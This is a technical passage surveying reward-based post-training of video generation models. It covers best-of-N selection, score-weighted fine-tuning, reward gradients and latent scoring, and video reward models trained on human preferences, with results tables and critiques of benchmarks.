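Ordinary fine-tuning gives every chosen clip the same weight, so a clip that barely passed Meta's annotators influences the model as much as the best one. Rejected clips have no influence. The model therefore does not learn how much better one clip is than another, or what was wrong with the rejected clips.

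Fine-tuning on selected videos also doesn't train the model on its own mistakes. Each training example mixes noise with a selected clip, so the loss evaluates the network's predictions mostly near the paths that lead from noise to good videos. During generation, small errors carry the sample away from those paths, and the network has to continue from points that training rarely covered. If a cup then sinks through a table, no term in the loss penalizes the error. More footage of cups may help, but a developer who has two generated clips, one with the error and one without, can use the comparison only by adding the good clip to the training set.

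### The best of N

Developers can do this systematically by generating $N$ clips for each prompt, selecting the best one with a scorer, and fine-tuning on the selected clips with the ordinary loss. A short calculation shows how far this shifts the training target.

Take all the clips that the reference model might produce for a prompt, and let $u$ be the share of them that score lower than a given clip. If no two clips tie, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random clip. The best of $N$ lies below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$, so its density is $N u^{N-1}$. Selection thus multiplies each clip's probability by that factor. For $N=4$, the very best clips become four times as likely and the median clip half as likely. The worst quarter shrinks from 25% of the clips to 0.4%. The KL divergence from the reference model is the average logarithm of the factor over the winners:

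$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log u\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

because the last integral equals $-1/N$. For $N=4$ this is 1.39 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For $N=16$ it is 1.84, and for $N=64$ it is 3.17. The number of clips to generate grows in proportion to $N$, but the shift grows only with its logarithm.

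Ties make the shift smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound. It applies to the winning clips, but a model trained on them fits them only approximately and can drift in other ways, for example by forgetting. The shift also accumulates over repeated rounds. If a model fitted the winners of one best-of-4 round perfectly, a second best-of-4 round would have the same target as a single best-of-16 round from the original model.

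In the earlier example, best-of-$N$ selection matches the target of explicit alignment exactly. The pretrained model makes lively clips 20% of the time, and the scorer gives 1 to a lively clip and 0 to a still one. With four attempts, the chance of at least one lively clip is $1-0.8^4$, or 59%. Ties are broken at random, so selection multiplies the reference probability of every lively clip by one factor and that of every still clip by another. The resulting distribution is the optimum of the explicit objective at $\beta\approx 0.57$. Because there are many ties, the shift is only 0.36 nats. With finer scores the two targets differ, because best-of-$N$ uses only the ranking of the clips, while the explicit optimum also depends on the size of the score differences.

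This method is implicit alignment in terms of its loss, but the procedure as a whole optimises a score. If the scorer favours oversaturated colours, the model will learn to produce them, so the "implicit" label is a poor guide to the risk. Li and colleagues classify VideoAgent, a method for robot control, as implicit, although it retrains its video model on the attempts that succeeded when a robot carried them out. Even Stable Video Diffusion involved some selection of this kind, because the team chose the final text-to-video checkpoint partly by human evaluation.

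### Weighting clips by a score

In *GigaVideo-1*, Bao, Lv and colleagues (2025) included the score in the loss. They wanted to improve the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 on 17 dimensions of VBench-2.0, a successor to VBench that tests areas such as human anatomy, mechanics and camera motion. A language model wrote prompts aimed at each weakness, and several existing video generators turned them into about 9,500 clips, so Wan2.1 was partly trained to imitate other models. The team added about 3,500 real clips, each paired with a synthetic clip generated from the same caption.

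For each synthetic clip, a language model wrote yes/no questions about what a correct video should show. A frozen vision-language model then gave the clip a score $r$ for how well it matched the expected answers. For a few dimensions, specialised vision models did the scoring instead. During training, the score weights the clip's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x,c)\,\big\|u_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2\Big].$$

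The printed equation has a minus sign before $r$, which would push the model away from high-scoring clips and contradicts the accompanying description. With a positive weight, the target is the distribution of the training clips multiplied by $r$. A clip with a score of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3, whereas ordinary fine-tuning weights them equally. A clip with a score of zero has no effect. No weight is negative, so the model still doesn't learn to avoid anything. The scores also rate clips from before training, so they don't reflect the mistakes the model makes as it changes. Li and colleagues list GigaVideo-1 under supervised fine-tuning, though it is close to the boundary of that category.

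An ablation, apparently on the human interaction dimension alone, compares the ways of using the data:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (pretrained Wan2.1) | 72.33 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all clips | 75.67 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clips with positive scores | 75.00 |
| Fine-tuning weighted by the scores | 80.67 |

Discarding the clips that scored zero did not improve the results, but weighting the rest added more than five points. The weighting may not explain the whole gain, because the full method also penalizes output that strays from real videos, and the ordinary runs presumably did not.

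Bao and colleagues report an average gain of about 4 points across the 17 dimensions for 4 GPU-hours of training, but with a separate run for each dimension. In their user study, which used only five prompts per dimension, people preferred the fine-tuned model's clips 88.8% of the time. For camera motion they preferred them 92.5% of the time, although the benchmark showed no gain there. When a single model was trained for all 17 dimensions, the average rose by only about 2 points, from 52.12 to 54.27. That model's score for keeping objects consistent from different viewpoints fell from 44.60 to 33.55, although the separate run for that dimension had raised it to 52.87.

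## From late 2023: following the gradient of a reward score

Best-of-$N$ selection and score weighting use only the value of a score. If the scorer is a neural network, developers can also compute the score's derivative with respect to each pixel of a generated clip, which is how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They can pass these derivatives back through the generator and adjust its weights so that its clips score higher. Researchers first did this with image generators, and Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended it to video in *InstructVideo*.

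### From the score back to the weights

Let $z_0$ be the starting noise and $z_N$ the latent after $N$ denoising steps, each of which computes $z_{k+1} = z_k + \frac1N u_\theta(z_k,t_k,c)$. The decoder turns $z_N$ into a video $y$, and the reward model gives it a score $r(y,c)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta r = \frac{\partial r}{\partial y}\;\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_N}\;\frac{dz_N}{d\theta}.$$

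The first factor comes from the reward model and the second from the decoder. The third is harder, because the same weights act at every step and a change at one step alters the input to all later ones. Adding up these effects gives

$$\frac{dz_N}{d\theta} = \frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} A_{N-1}\cdots A_{k+1}\,\frac{\partial u_\theta(z_k,t_k,c)}{\partial\theta},\qquad A_j = I+\frac1N\,\frac{\partial u_\theta(z_j,t_j,c)}{\partial z_j}.$$

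Each term is the effect of the weights at one step, and the matrices $A_j$ carry that effect through the remaining steps. Older diffusion samplers use different coefficients but have the same structure.

Backpropagation computes this product from the score backwards. For that it needs the intermediate values that each layer produced on the way forward. Pretraining has to keep them for a single pass through the network, whereas a reward gradient through $K$ steps needs them for $K$ passes, or $2K$ with guidance. Every pass holds values for every frame. Apart from the weights, memory use is therefore roughly

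$$M \approx K F a + F_{\text{dec}}\, b ,$$

where $F$ is the number of frames, $a$ the memory per frame and step, $F_{\text{dec}}$ the number of frames decoded and scored, and $b$ the memory each of those takes up in the decoder and reward model. The second term is large because the decoder works up to full resolution. An 81-frame clip at 1280×720 has about 75 million pixels, so a single decoder layer with 100 channels at that resolution would produce 7.5 billion numbers, or 15 gigabytes at two bytes each.

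Gradient checkpointing lowers $a$ and $b$ by discarding most intermediate values and recomputing them when needed, which takes extra time. Truncation lowers $K$ by treating $z_{N-K}$ as a constant and keeping only the last $K$ terms of the sum. With $K=1$, the gradient covers only what the last step can change, which is mostly fine detail. But in most models all steps share the same weights, so the update also changes the early steps, where composition and motion form. The gradient contains no information about how the update affects those steps.

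### Three early methods

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned ModelScopeT2V, an open model that generates 16 frames of 256×256 pixels. They added noise to a real clip, up to 60% of the noise schedule, and had the model denoise it in 12 steps, rather than starting from pure noise and taking 20. They computed gradients only through the last step and trained a LoRA adapter with 0.1% as many parameters as the model. Their reward was HPSv2, an image scorer trained on people's choices between pairs of images.

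Scoring frames densely made motion less continuous, so the researchers divided each clip into four segments and scored one random frame from each. When the four scores had equal weight, shapes still twitched and colours jittered. The researchers therefore multiplied the score of frame $i$ by $e^{-|i-F/2|}$. In a 16-frame clip, this gives frames in the first and last quarters less than 2% of the central frame's weight, so the reward depended almost entirely on the middle of the clip.

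Two annotators with research experience in generative models compared clips for 100 prompts. They preferred the fine-tuned model's visual quality in 75.5% of comparisons and the original's in 9.0%, a wide gap, though two raters are few. They called 57% of comparisons a tie on prompt following. The fine-tuned model's videos also received higher reward scores than its training clips, and the watermarks that run through those clips gradually faded from its output, whereas imitating the clips would have preserved them. Yuan and colleagues stopped after 20,000 steps because further training could make the videos worse even as the score rose.

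*T2V-Turbo* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoided backpropagating through the chain of denoising steps by combining rewards with distillation. Its student model learns to jump from any point on the denoising path to a finished clip in one pass. Distillation already produces these one-pass clips, so the team decoded and scored them, and the gradient passed through the generator only once. One reward was the HPSv2.1 score on six random frames, and the other came from a network that compares a whole clip with its prompt. The training loss was the distillation loss minus a weighted sum of the two rewards.

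On 700 prompts, crowdworkers preferred the student's four-step clips to its teacher's 50-step clips, with each of two teachers. With VideoCrafter2 as the teacher, the student's VBench Total Score was 73.97 when trained without rewards and 81.01 with them, compared with 80.44 for the teacher. The VBench gain for a student of ModelScopeT2V is less reliable evidence because its video reward was ViCLIP, which VBench itself uses for three of its 16 dimensions.

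*Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) introduced VADER, a more general method. VADER can pass gradients back through any number of denoising steps, but the team found that one step gave competitive results. They decoded only a random subset of frames and trained LoRA adapters with gradient checkpointing. An average run took 12 hours on two 48-gigabyte GPUs, and the code can run on a single 16-gigabyte GPU.

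VADER's rewards included image scorers for aesthetics and prompt match, and an object detector that rewarded the absence of books. To score whole clips, VADER used an action classifier and V-JEPA, a network that predicts hidden parts of a video from the rest. In a comparison with ModelScope, 79% of 100 responses favoured VADER for quality and 61% for prompt match. The 61% is only just distinguishable from an even split, although the reward in this test was an image scorer meant to improve prompt match.

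Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared VADER with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses only the value of the score. On unseen prompts, VADER raised the aesthetic score from 4.49 to 7.12, while DDPO reached 4.52. The gap widened as resolution increased. They attribute this to the amount of feedback, since a gradient supplies a value for every pixel while DDPO receives one number per clip. The result is good evidence that gradients raise a score quickly, but we can infer little from it about video quality, because the test score was also the training objective.

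### What frame scores leave out

A reward that averages frame scores has the form

$$R(y,c) = \frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F} g(y_i,c),$$

where $y_i$ is frame $i$. Shuffling the frames leaves $R$ unchanged, so a man walking forwards scores the same as the same man walking backwards. An average also never exceeds its largest term. Repeating the best frame of a clip $F$ times therefore gives a frozen clip that scores at least as high as the original. Motion can even lower the score, since moving frames are often blurred and an image scorer may mark them down for it. And because the gradient at each frame ignores its neighbours, it can push adjacent frames in different directions, which may explain the twitching that Yuan and colleagues saw.

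Prabhudesai and colleagues recognised that frame rewards could make all frames identical. They did not see this happen and suggest that pretraining prevented it. Li, Feng and colleagues measured the effect by training students with each reward separately:

| Teacher | Reward | Aesthetic quality | Background consistency | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScopeT2V | none | 48.99 | 97.30 | 46.11 |
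| ModelScopeT2V | frames | 64.69 | 99.59 | 38.33 |
| ModelScopeT2V | whole clip | 51.70 | 97.67 | 55.00 |
| ModelScopeT2V | both | 60.04 | 98.71 | 66.39 |
| VideoCrafter2 | none | 54.56 | 96.05 | 42.50 |
| VideoCrafter2 | frames | 63.08 | 97.31 | 47.50 |
| VideoCrafter2 | whole clip | 58.66 | 96.69 | 25.00 |
| VideoCrafter2 | both | 63.04 | 97.02 | 49.17 |

With ModelScopeT2V, the frame reward improved appearance and consistency but reduced motion, as expected from the argument above. With VideoCrafter2, the frame reward slightly increased motion, while the whole-clip reward sharply reduced it. So scoring the whole clip doesn't always preserve motion better than scoring frames. The whole-clip networks had learned to match videos with text, and a nearly still clip can match a prompt well.

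VADER's action classifier shows the same weakness. For the prompt "A person eating donuts", the classifier had often misclassified the original model's clips as baking cookies. After training, the model generated donuts with more colour and sprinkles, and made the person's face clearer. The score for the action rose mainly because of these changes in appearance.

### Scoring the latent directly

By 2025, open models produced 81 frames at a time, and decoding them all during training had become a serious obstacle. One workaround was to decode and score only the first frame, but a single frame shows no motion. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored the latents without decoding them. A video generator already processes noisy latents, so they took the first eight transformer blocks of a 14-billion-parameter Wan model, added a small scoring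 head, and trained this network on generated portrait clips that annotators had labelled good or bad according to physical plausibility and deformities. The reward model was right on about 84% of held-out clips, with little difference between light and heavy noise.

In their method, PRFL, the generator starts from pure noise and runs without gradients up to a random step. It takes one more step with gradients, and the reward model scores the latent while it is still noisy. The chain rule shrinks to

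$$\nabla_\theta r = \frac1N\;\frac{\partial r(z_{k+1},t_{k+1},c)}{\partial z_{k+1}}\;\frac{\partial u_\theta(z_k,t_k,c)}{\partial\theta}.$$

Here $k$ can be any step, so early steps also receive a direct signal. PRFL alternates these updates with ordinary fine-tuning on real videos to limit over-optimisation.

Backpropagating through the decoder for all 81 frames ran out of memory. The version that decoded only the first frame used 55.47 GB and took 72.38 seconds per training step. PRFL used more memory, 66.81 GB, but took 51.11 seconds per step, making it 1.42 times as fast. PRFL saves memory relative to the 81-frame version, but the size of that saving is unknown because that version could not run. Some of PRFL's speed probably comes from stopping at a random step, which skips half of the denoising on average.

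The next table gives results for Wan2.1-14B at 480p. Mi and colleagues used 100 portrait prompts of their own as well as the public benchmarks.

| Training | Dynamic degree, portraits | Dynamic degree, VBench | Human anatomy, VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.00 | 68.06 | 74.38 |
| SFT on real videos | 44.00 | 62.50 | 84.80 |
| Image reward on first frame | 38.00 | 62.50 | 84.87 |
| PRFL, early steps only | 51.00 | 48.61 | 78.47 |
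| PRFL, middle steps only | 51.00 | 76.39 | 80.92 |
| PRFL, late steps only | 44.00 | 58.33 | 84.07 |
| PRFL, all steps | 68.00 | 76.39 | 89.84 |

Rewarding only the late steps produced no more motion than SFT, which suggests that the truncation in earlier methods limited motion. Rewarding only the early steps did worst on VBench, however, so the usual claim that motion is decided early is too simple. The gain on VBench amounts to only six more moving clips, given 72 prompts and apparently one clip for each. At 720p the gain was larger, from 61.11 to 84.72. SFT alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in anatomy. Thirty people compared clips for 25 prompts and preferred PRFL to the other trained models, but the study did not include the pretrained model.

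Other papers have adopted latent scoring for similar reasons. *Euphonium* (2026) uses it to save the memory the decoder would need, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it also avoids backpropagation through a large reward model. *CoRe* (2026) documents that generators can exploit a latent reward model too if it stays fixed during training.

### Keeping a face the same

For some goals the last steps are the right ones to train. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, wanted people to keep their faces when a model animates a photograph. Faces tend to drift when they are small in the picture and the person moves a lot. The team's method, IPRO, uses a face recognition network $\phi$ to compare every generated frame $y_i$ with every frame $y^*_j$ of a real video of the same person:

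$$R = \frac{1}{F'F}\sum_{i=1}^{F'}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\cos\big(\phi(y_i),\phi(y^*_j)\big).$$

The real video shows the face from several angles and with several expressions, so the model gains less by copying the expression in the photograph.

To keep training computationally manageable, the team used a distilled version of Wan 2.2 that needs eight steps and no guidance, and backpropagated through the last four. They trained only the part of the model that handles low noise, which left the early steps unchanged. After 100 updates, face similarity on the 27-billion-parameter model rose from 0.578 to 0.694, while dynamic degree barely changed, from 19.45 to 19.17. Backpropagating through one step gave a face similarity of 0.659, and adding a fifth step improved almost nothing over four. Training on high-noise steps instead gave 0.646.

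IPRO also uses a KL penalty. At each trained step, the penalty is proportional to $\|u_\theta - u_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, the squared difference between the velocities that the trained model and the reference model predict. Without the penalty, face similarity rose to 0.754, but a vision-language model judged 58% of the clips to have unnaturally rigid faces, compared with 7% before training and 10% with the full method. Removing the comparison with all real frames had a similar effect: face similarity was 0.739, and 52% of clips had rigid faces.

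Shen and colleagues also tried DPO, which reached 0.628, and GRPO, which estimates the direction of improvement from the scores of several clips and reached 0.633. In a study with 50 photographs, 96 volunteers rated IPRO better than the original models at preserving identity and about the same on motion and visual quality. These ratings matter because the similarity measure is close to the training reward.

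### When the gradient is missing or wrong

All of these methods need a differentiable reward. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) gets one from a vision-language model. In its simplest version, the model answers whether a clip matches its prompt, and the reward is the log-probability of the answer. Other useful scores provide no gradient in practice. The video experiments in *FewStepRL* (2026) used a reward with two frame-based terms, one term for motion quality, and one for prompt match, but only the frame-based terms were differentiable. The gradient methods therefore received no direct signal about motion, even though the reported reward included it.

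A reward model's gradient can also be wrong when its score is nearly right. *FewStepRL* reports that running the frame scorer at lower numerical precision changed its scores by only about 0.003 but rotated the gradient by 76.2 degrees on average. The cosine of that angle is 0.24, so a small step along the rotated gradient would raise the score only about a quarter as much as a step of the same length along the correct one.

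## From 2024: learning to score videos from human judgements

These gradient methods mostly took their scores from networks trained on still images or on matching clips with captions. Few of these networks had learned from human judgements of whole generated videos, which a reward for motion needs. From 2024, research teams collected tens of thousands of these judgements and trained reward models on them.

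### From choices to scores

Annotators can give a clip a score, say from 1 to 5, or choose between two clips for the same prompt. Choices capture finer distinctions, because two clips may both deserve a 4 although one is slightly better. But best-of-$N$ selection and reward gradients need a score for each clip, which the Bradley–Terry model (1952) derives from the choices.

It assumes that odds multiply. If people prefer clip A to clip B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C at 6 to 1. The logarithms of the odds then add up, so every clip can have a score $r$ such that the log-odds of A over B equal $r_A-r_B$. Solving for the probability gives

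$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Training looks for scores that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. With $x^w$ for the preferred clip and $x^l$ for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x^w,c)-r(x^l,c)\big).$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the preferred clip's score is $-(1-\sigma(r^w-r^l))$, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes the weights. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the loss, and both clips share a prompt, so the loss doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare.

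Annotators often see no difference between two clips, and the formula has no probability for that. An extension from 1967 divides the odds of each win by a number $\theta>1$, so that a clip has to be better by some margin before people are likely to choose it:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A}} .$$

The tie gets the remaining probability:

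$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A})} .$$

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the label that the annotators gave. With $\theta=5$ the probabilities are:

| $r_A-r_B$ | A wins | Tie | B wins | A wins, model without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 59.6% | 37.7% | 2.6% | 88.1% |
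| 4 | 91.6% | 8.0% | 0.4% | 98.2% |

If the annotators call a pair a tie, the loss is 2.52 when the two scores differ by 4 and 0.41 when they are equal. Training on ties therefore moves the scores of tied videos closer together, whereas the plain model learns nothing from ties.

### VideoReward and two alternatives

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the version with ties, at $\theta=5$, to train a reward model called VideoReward in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They generated 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts with 12 video generators, then paired clips from different generators to make 182,000 comparisons. Earlier preference datasets consisted mostly of short, low-resolution clips from generators older than Sora. In this dataset, six newer systems, such as Kling 1.5 and Runway's Gen-3, produced about 82% of the clips compared, counting a clip each time it appears.

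Annotators compared each pair of videos on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, choosing A, B or a tie for each. Visual quality covered what a still frame can show, such as sharpness, detail and plausible bodies. Motion quality covered stability, naturalness and physical plausibility, and required clearly visible movement. Text alignment covered whether subjects, actions, setting and camera matched the prompt. Three people judged each pair, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

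VideoReward is a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters that processes two frames per second of video. It computes each score at a special token in its input. A token can use only the input that comes before it, so Liu and colleagues placed the tokens for visual and motion quality after the video but before the prompt. With a single token at the end, changing the prompt could change a clip's visual-quality score.

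Two other reward models from 2024 score clips differently. VideoScore, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, is trained to reproduce people's absolute ratings by minimising squared error. VisionReward, built on a 12-billion-parameter model, scores a clip by taking a weighted average of its answers to 64 yes/no questions. Liu and colleagues compared all three models on GenAI-Bench, which has clips of about two seconds from mostly older generators, and on their own VideoGen-RewardBench, which has 26,500 pairs from 12 newer generators. The table gives the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, in which the model gave the higher score to the clip that annotators preferred.

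| Reward model | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench, overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| VisionReward | 72.4 | 67.6 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| VideoReward | 72.9 | 73.6 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 72.2 |

VideoScore did no better than guessing on the newer clips. A reward model can therefore become outdated as generators improve, which is a serious weakness if developers want to use it to train the next generator. The last three columns overstate VideoReward's advantage because the other two models had to use one overall score for all three qualities.

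The same annotators had also marked each clip from 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues could test whether choices make better training data than marks. A model trained on the marks agreed with people on 70.2% of pairs overall, compared with 72.6% for one trained on the choices with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Most of the gain was in motion, where agreement rose from 65.6% to 73.5%. Modelling ties added less than a percentage point to this measure. It helped more when the model also had to identify ties, raising accuracy from 52.3% to 60.5% for visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% for motion.

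Keeping the three scores separate matters because they conflict. Liu and colleagues steered a generator during sampling with a related reward model that scores noisy latents. When they weighted visual and motion quality equally and ignored the prompt, the steered clips beat unsteered ones 93% of the time on motion but only 27% of the time on text alignment. When they used text alignment alone, the steered clips won 46% of the time on motion and 70% on text alignment. VideoReward scored the clips in both cases. Its scores also supplied the training pairs for Flow-DPO, the paper's version of direct preference optimisation.

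A reviewer's final verdict doesn't record how far the annotators disagreed. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, treated disagreement as noise. They trained a scorer on the clips that four raters had marked almost identically, then replaced the ratings of all other clips with its output. The smallest Wan 2.1 model averaged 69.6 over seven automatic measures when fine-tuned with a reward model based on the corrected data, against 68.2 with the raw data. But some disagreement reflects differences in taste, and this procedure removes it along with the mistakes. The reward model predicts a distribution of scores to represent uncertainty, but the training target puts all probability on one score, so the loss is lowest when the prediction does the same.

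### Judging harm

VideoReward has no separate safety score. Its annotators considered disturbing content as part of visual quality, and the model's input includes an instruction to give the lowest score to any clip with political, violent or adult material. But the annotators also flagged unsafe clips, which the team removed from the dataset, so the model would have had few, if any, examples of what it is supposed to penalise.

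*SafeSora* (2024) had addressed safety directly half a year earlier. It adapts the "helpful, harmless and honest" standard for language-model assistants to video generation. The dataset contains 14,711 prompts, 57,333 videos with their prompts, and 51,691 sets of human preferences on several aspects. Most detectors of harmful content examine only the video, whereas *SafeSora* assesses it together with the prompt. For example, footage of a man accepting an envelope is unremarkable unless the prompt named a real politician and asked for a bribe.

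SafeSora trains a moderation model on these labels, as well as preference models that predict people's choices. It also tests two simple alignment methods, one that trains a component to refine the prompt and one that fine-tunes the diffusion model. These experiments show that people's judgements of harm can serve as training data for video. They are weaker evidence about current generators, because the clips date from mid-2024 or earlier and VideoScore's results show that a scorer can transfer badly to newer generators.

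Little published work still appears to address post-training specifically for video safety as of late 2026. The survey by Li and colleagues lists safety-aware generation among the open challenges. Most new reward models score motion, visual quality and prompt following. Developers of commercial systems may do more post-training for safety than they publish.

### What the scores respond to

Two clips from different generators differ in many ways at once, so a reward model can pick the preferred one without detecting the quality the annotators had in mind. For *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) therefore built pairs with a controlled difference. They took clips from Wan 2.2's larger text-to-video model and made a worse version of each, so the original is better by construction and no one has to label the pair. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight ways of making a clip worse.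 The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each of nine reward models, and human raters, preferred the original.

| Change to the original | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments in a different order | 60.8 | 60.8 | 100 |
| Frames held, so that motion stutters | 71.6 | 71.6 | 93 |
| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | 84.7 | 84.7 | 100 |
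| One attribute of the prompt changed | 74.1 | 78.9 | 98 |
| 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 84 |
| 5B generator, same first frame | 73.6 | 76.3 | 98 |
| 5B generator | 77.9 | 89.6 | 98 |
| 1.3B generator | 64.9 | 81.6 | 100 |

The last three changes replace the generator and so deliberately alter several properties at once. The human figures rest on only 45 pairs per change, but the gap on reordered clips is far too wide for the small sample to matter. The reordering test used the 1,000 originals with the most motion, where a wrong order is easiest to notice. Six of the nine reward models did no better than chance on it. One of them, PickScore, scores each frame separately, so frame order cannot affect its score. The others receive the frames as a sequence but still mostly fail to use the order.

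Showing the models more frames helped them detect stuttering, but only VideoReward also got better at detecting reordering, reaching 66.1% on reordered clips at its best setting. Two general vision-language models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 58.9% and 57.1%, so the weakness does not come from reward-model training alone.

Existing benchmarks don't detect this problem. When Li, He and colleagues reran VideoGen-RewardBench, a newer model, UnifiedReward-2.0, came first with 77.5%, ahead of VideoReward with 73.2%, but it scored only 52.6% on reordered clips. They also tested a predictor that is given only the names of the two generators that made the clips and picks the one that usually wins. It matched 77.4% of the human labels, more than VideoReward did.

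This doesn't prove that VideoReward recognises generators instead of judging quality, because better generators do make better clips. However, clips from VBench-2.0 provide some direct evidence that it recognises generators. VideoReward picked clips from Kling and CogVideo, which were in its training data, more often than people did, and clips from Sora and HunyuanVideo, which were not, less often. With only four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

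### Training on constructed pairs

Li, He and colleagues also made 160,000 training pairs with the same eight changes. From these they trained IsoVRM-Q2, which starts from the same base model as VideoReward and uses no human preference labels, and IsoVRM-VR, which starts from VideoReward itself. Accuracy on reordered clips rose to 84.9% and 89.5%. These figures show that a small model can learn to detect the change, but the test applies the same changes to new prompts. Agreement with human labels is a better test of whether the training generalises:

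| Benchmark | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 |

IsoVRM-Q2 comes close to VideoReward on the first two benchmarks, even though it was trained without human comparisons. Both IsoVRM models do better than VideoReward on VBench-2.0, where two of the four generators were new to VideoReward. The MJ-Bench-Video results are weak evidence because only 116 pairs were used here, and IsoVRM-VR leads by just three. Learning to spot shuffled segments did not improve temporal understanding more broadly. On two tests that involved choosing the right caption for a video, IsoVRM-VR scored 69.7% against VideoReward's 69.5% on one, and 18.4% against 21.3% on the other.

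The team then trained a 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 generator by reinforcement learning with each reward model. Raters preferred the IsoVRM-Q2 version to the VideoReward version in 56.2% of 240 judgements, and the IsoVRM-VR version in 57.1%. These leads are tentative because each comparison covers only 80 prompts, with three ratings per prompt.

The average VBench-2.0 score was 47.3 before training, 49.0 with VideoReward, 49.8 with IsoVRM-Q2 and 51.5 with IsoVRM-VR. Most of the advantage over VideoReward comes from one of the 18 dimensions, consistency between viewpoints, where both IsoVRM models score about 70 and VideoReward scores 33.4. Without that dimension, IsoVRM-Q2 would fall behind VideoReward, and IsoVRM-VR's lead would shrink to about half a point. The score for motion order fell from 19.9 before training to 17.7 with IsoVRM-Q2 and 13.8 with IsoVRM-VR, probably because generators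 seldom produce clips with shuffled segments, so rewarding them for avoiding such clips does little to help them perform actions in the order a prompt describes.

### Checking before scoring

Two projects from 2026 changed how the scorer calculates a score, rather than changing the pairs. In *FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model first breaks the prompt into yes/no requirements and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. A multimodal model then checks every requirement against frames from the clip. The score for instruction following is the share of requirements met, weighted by importance.

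For the prompt "a woman in a red coat feeds two swans at dusk", the list might contain the feeding (importance 5), the number of swans (3), the coat (2) and the time of day (2). A clip with a blue coat but no other mistake would score 10/12, or 0.83.

Errors in physics or anatomy may affect things that the prompt never mentions. For world coherence, a separate model therefore lists the objects and actions in the clip without seeing the prompt, and a language model writes questions about each. The pipeline averages the answers for each object or action before combining them, so a busy scene does not lose points just for having more questions. For visual quality, the pipeline uses a fixed list of common defects.

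Running several large models on every clip is too slow for training a generator. Zhang and colleagues ran the pipeline once on 29,348 videos, turned the results into 88,044 written assessments with scores, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to produce both in one pass. On 250 videos that experts had rated from 1 to 5, the trained model's scores were off by 0.78 points on average, compared with 1.33 for the base model and 1.08 for GPT-5. Training reduced the error most for world coherence, from 1.79 to 0.86, but GPT-5 remained slightly better at judging instruction following.

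When the trained model picked the best of eight clips from the smallest Wan 2.1 generator, the VBench Total Score was 82.36, compared with 80.40 for a random choice and 81.64 for VideoScore2, a successor to VideoScore. Zhang and colleagues had not yet used the trained model to train a generator. Selecting among eight clips is a less demanding test than training, which can lead a generator to produce clips unlike those the scorer was trained on.

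In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) address a problem they call scalar drift, in which a model's scores bunch together or shift with the wording of the request. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, to rate 240 videos from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.75 with a standard deviation of 0.20, while people's averaged 3.65. In 182 of 240 pairs, both clips got the same score, which gives a generator nothing to learn from.

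Part of the remedy is to read the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings instead of the rating it writes:

$$s=\sum_{v=1}^{5} v\,P(v).$$

If a model puts 60% probability on a score of 5 and 40% on a score of 4, the weighted average is 4.6 instead of 5. Using this average almost eliminated ties. Adding a rubric, a list of criteria with weights and scoring advice, spread the scores further but lowered accuracy on pairs from 79.5% to 75.4%.

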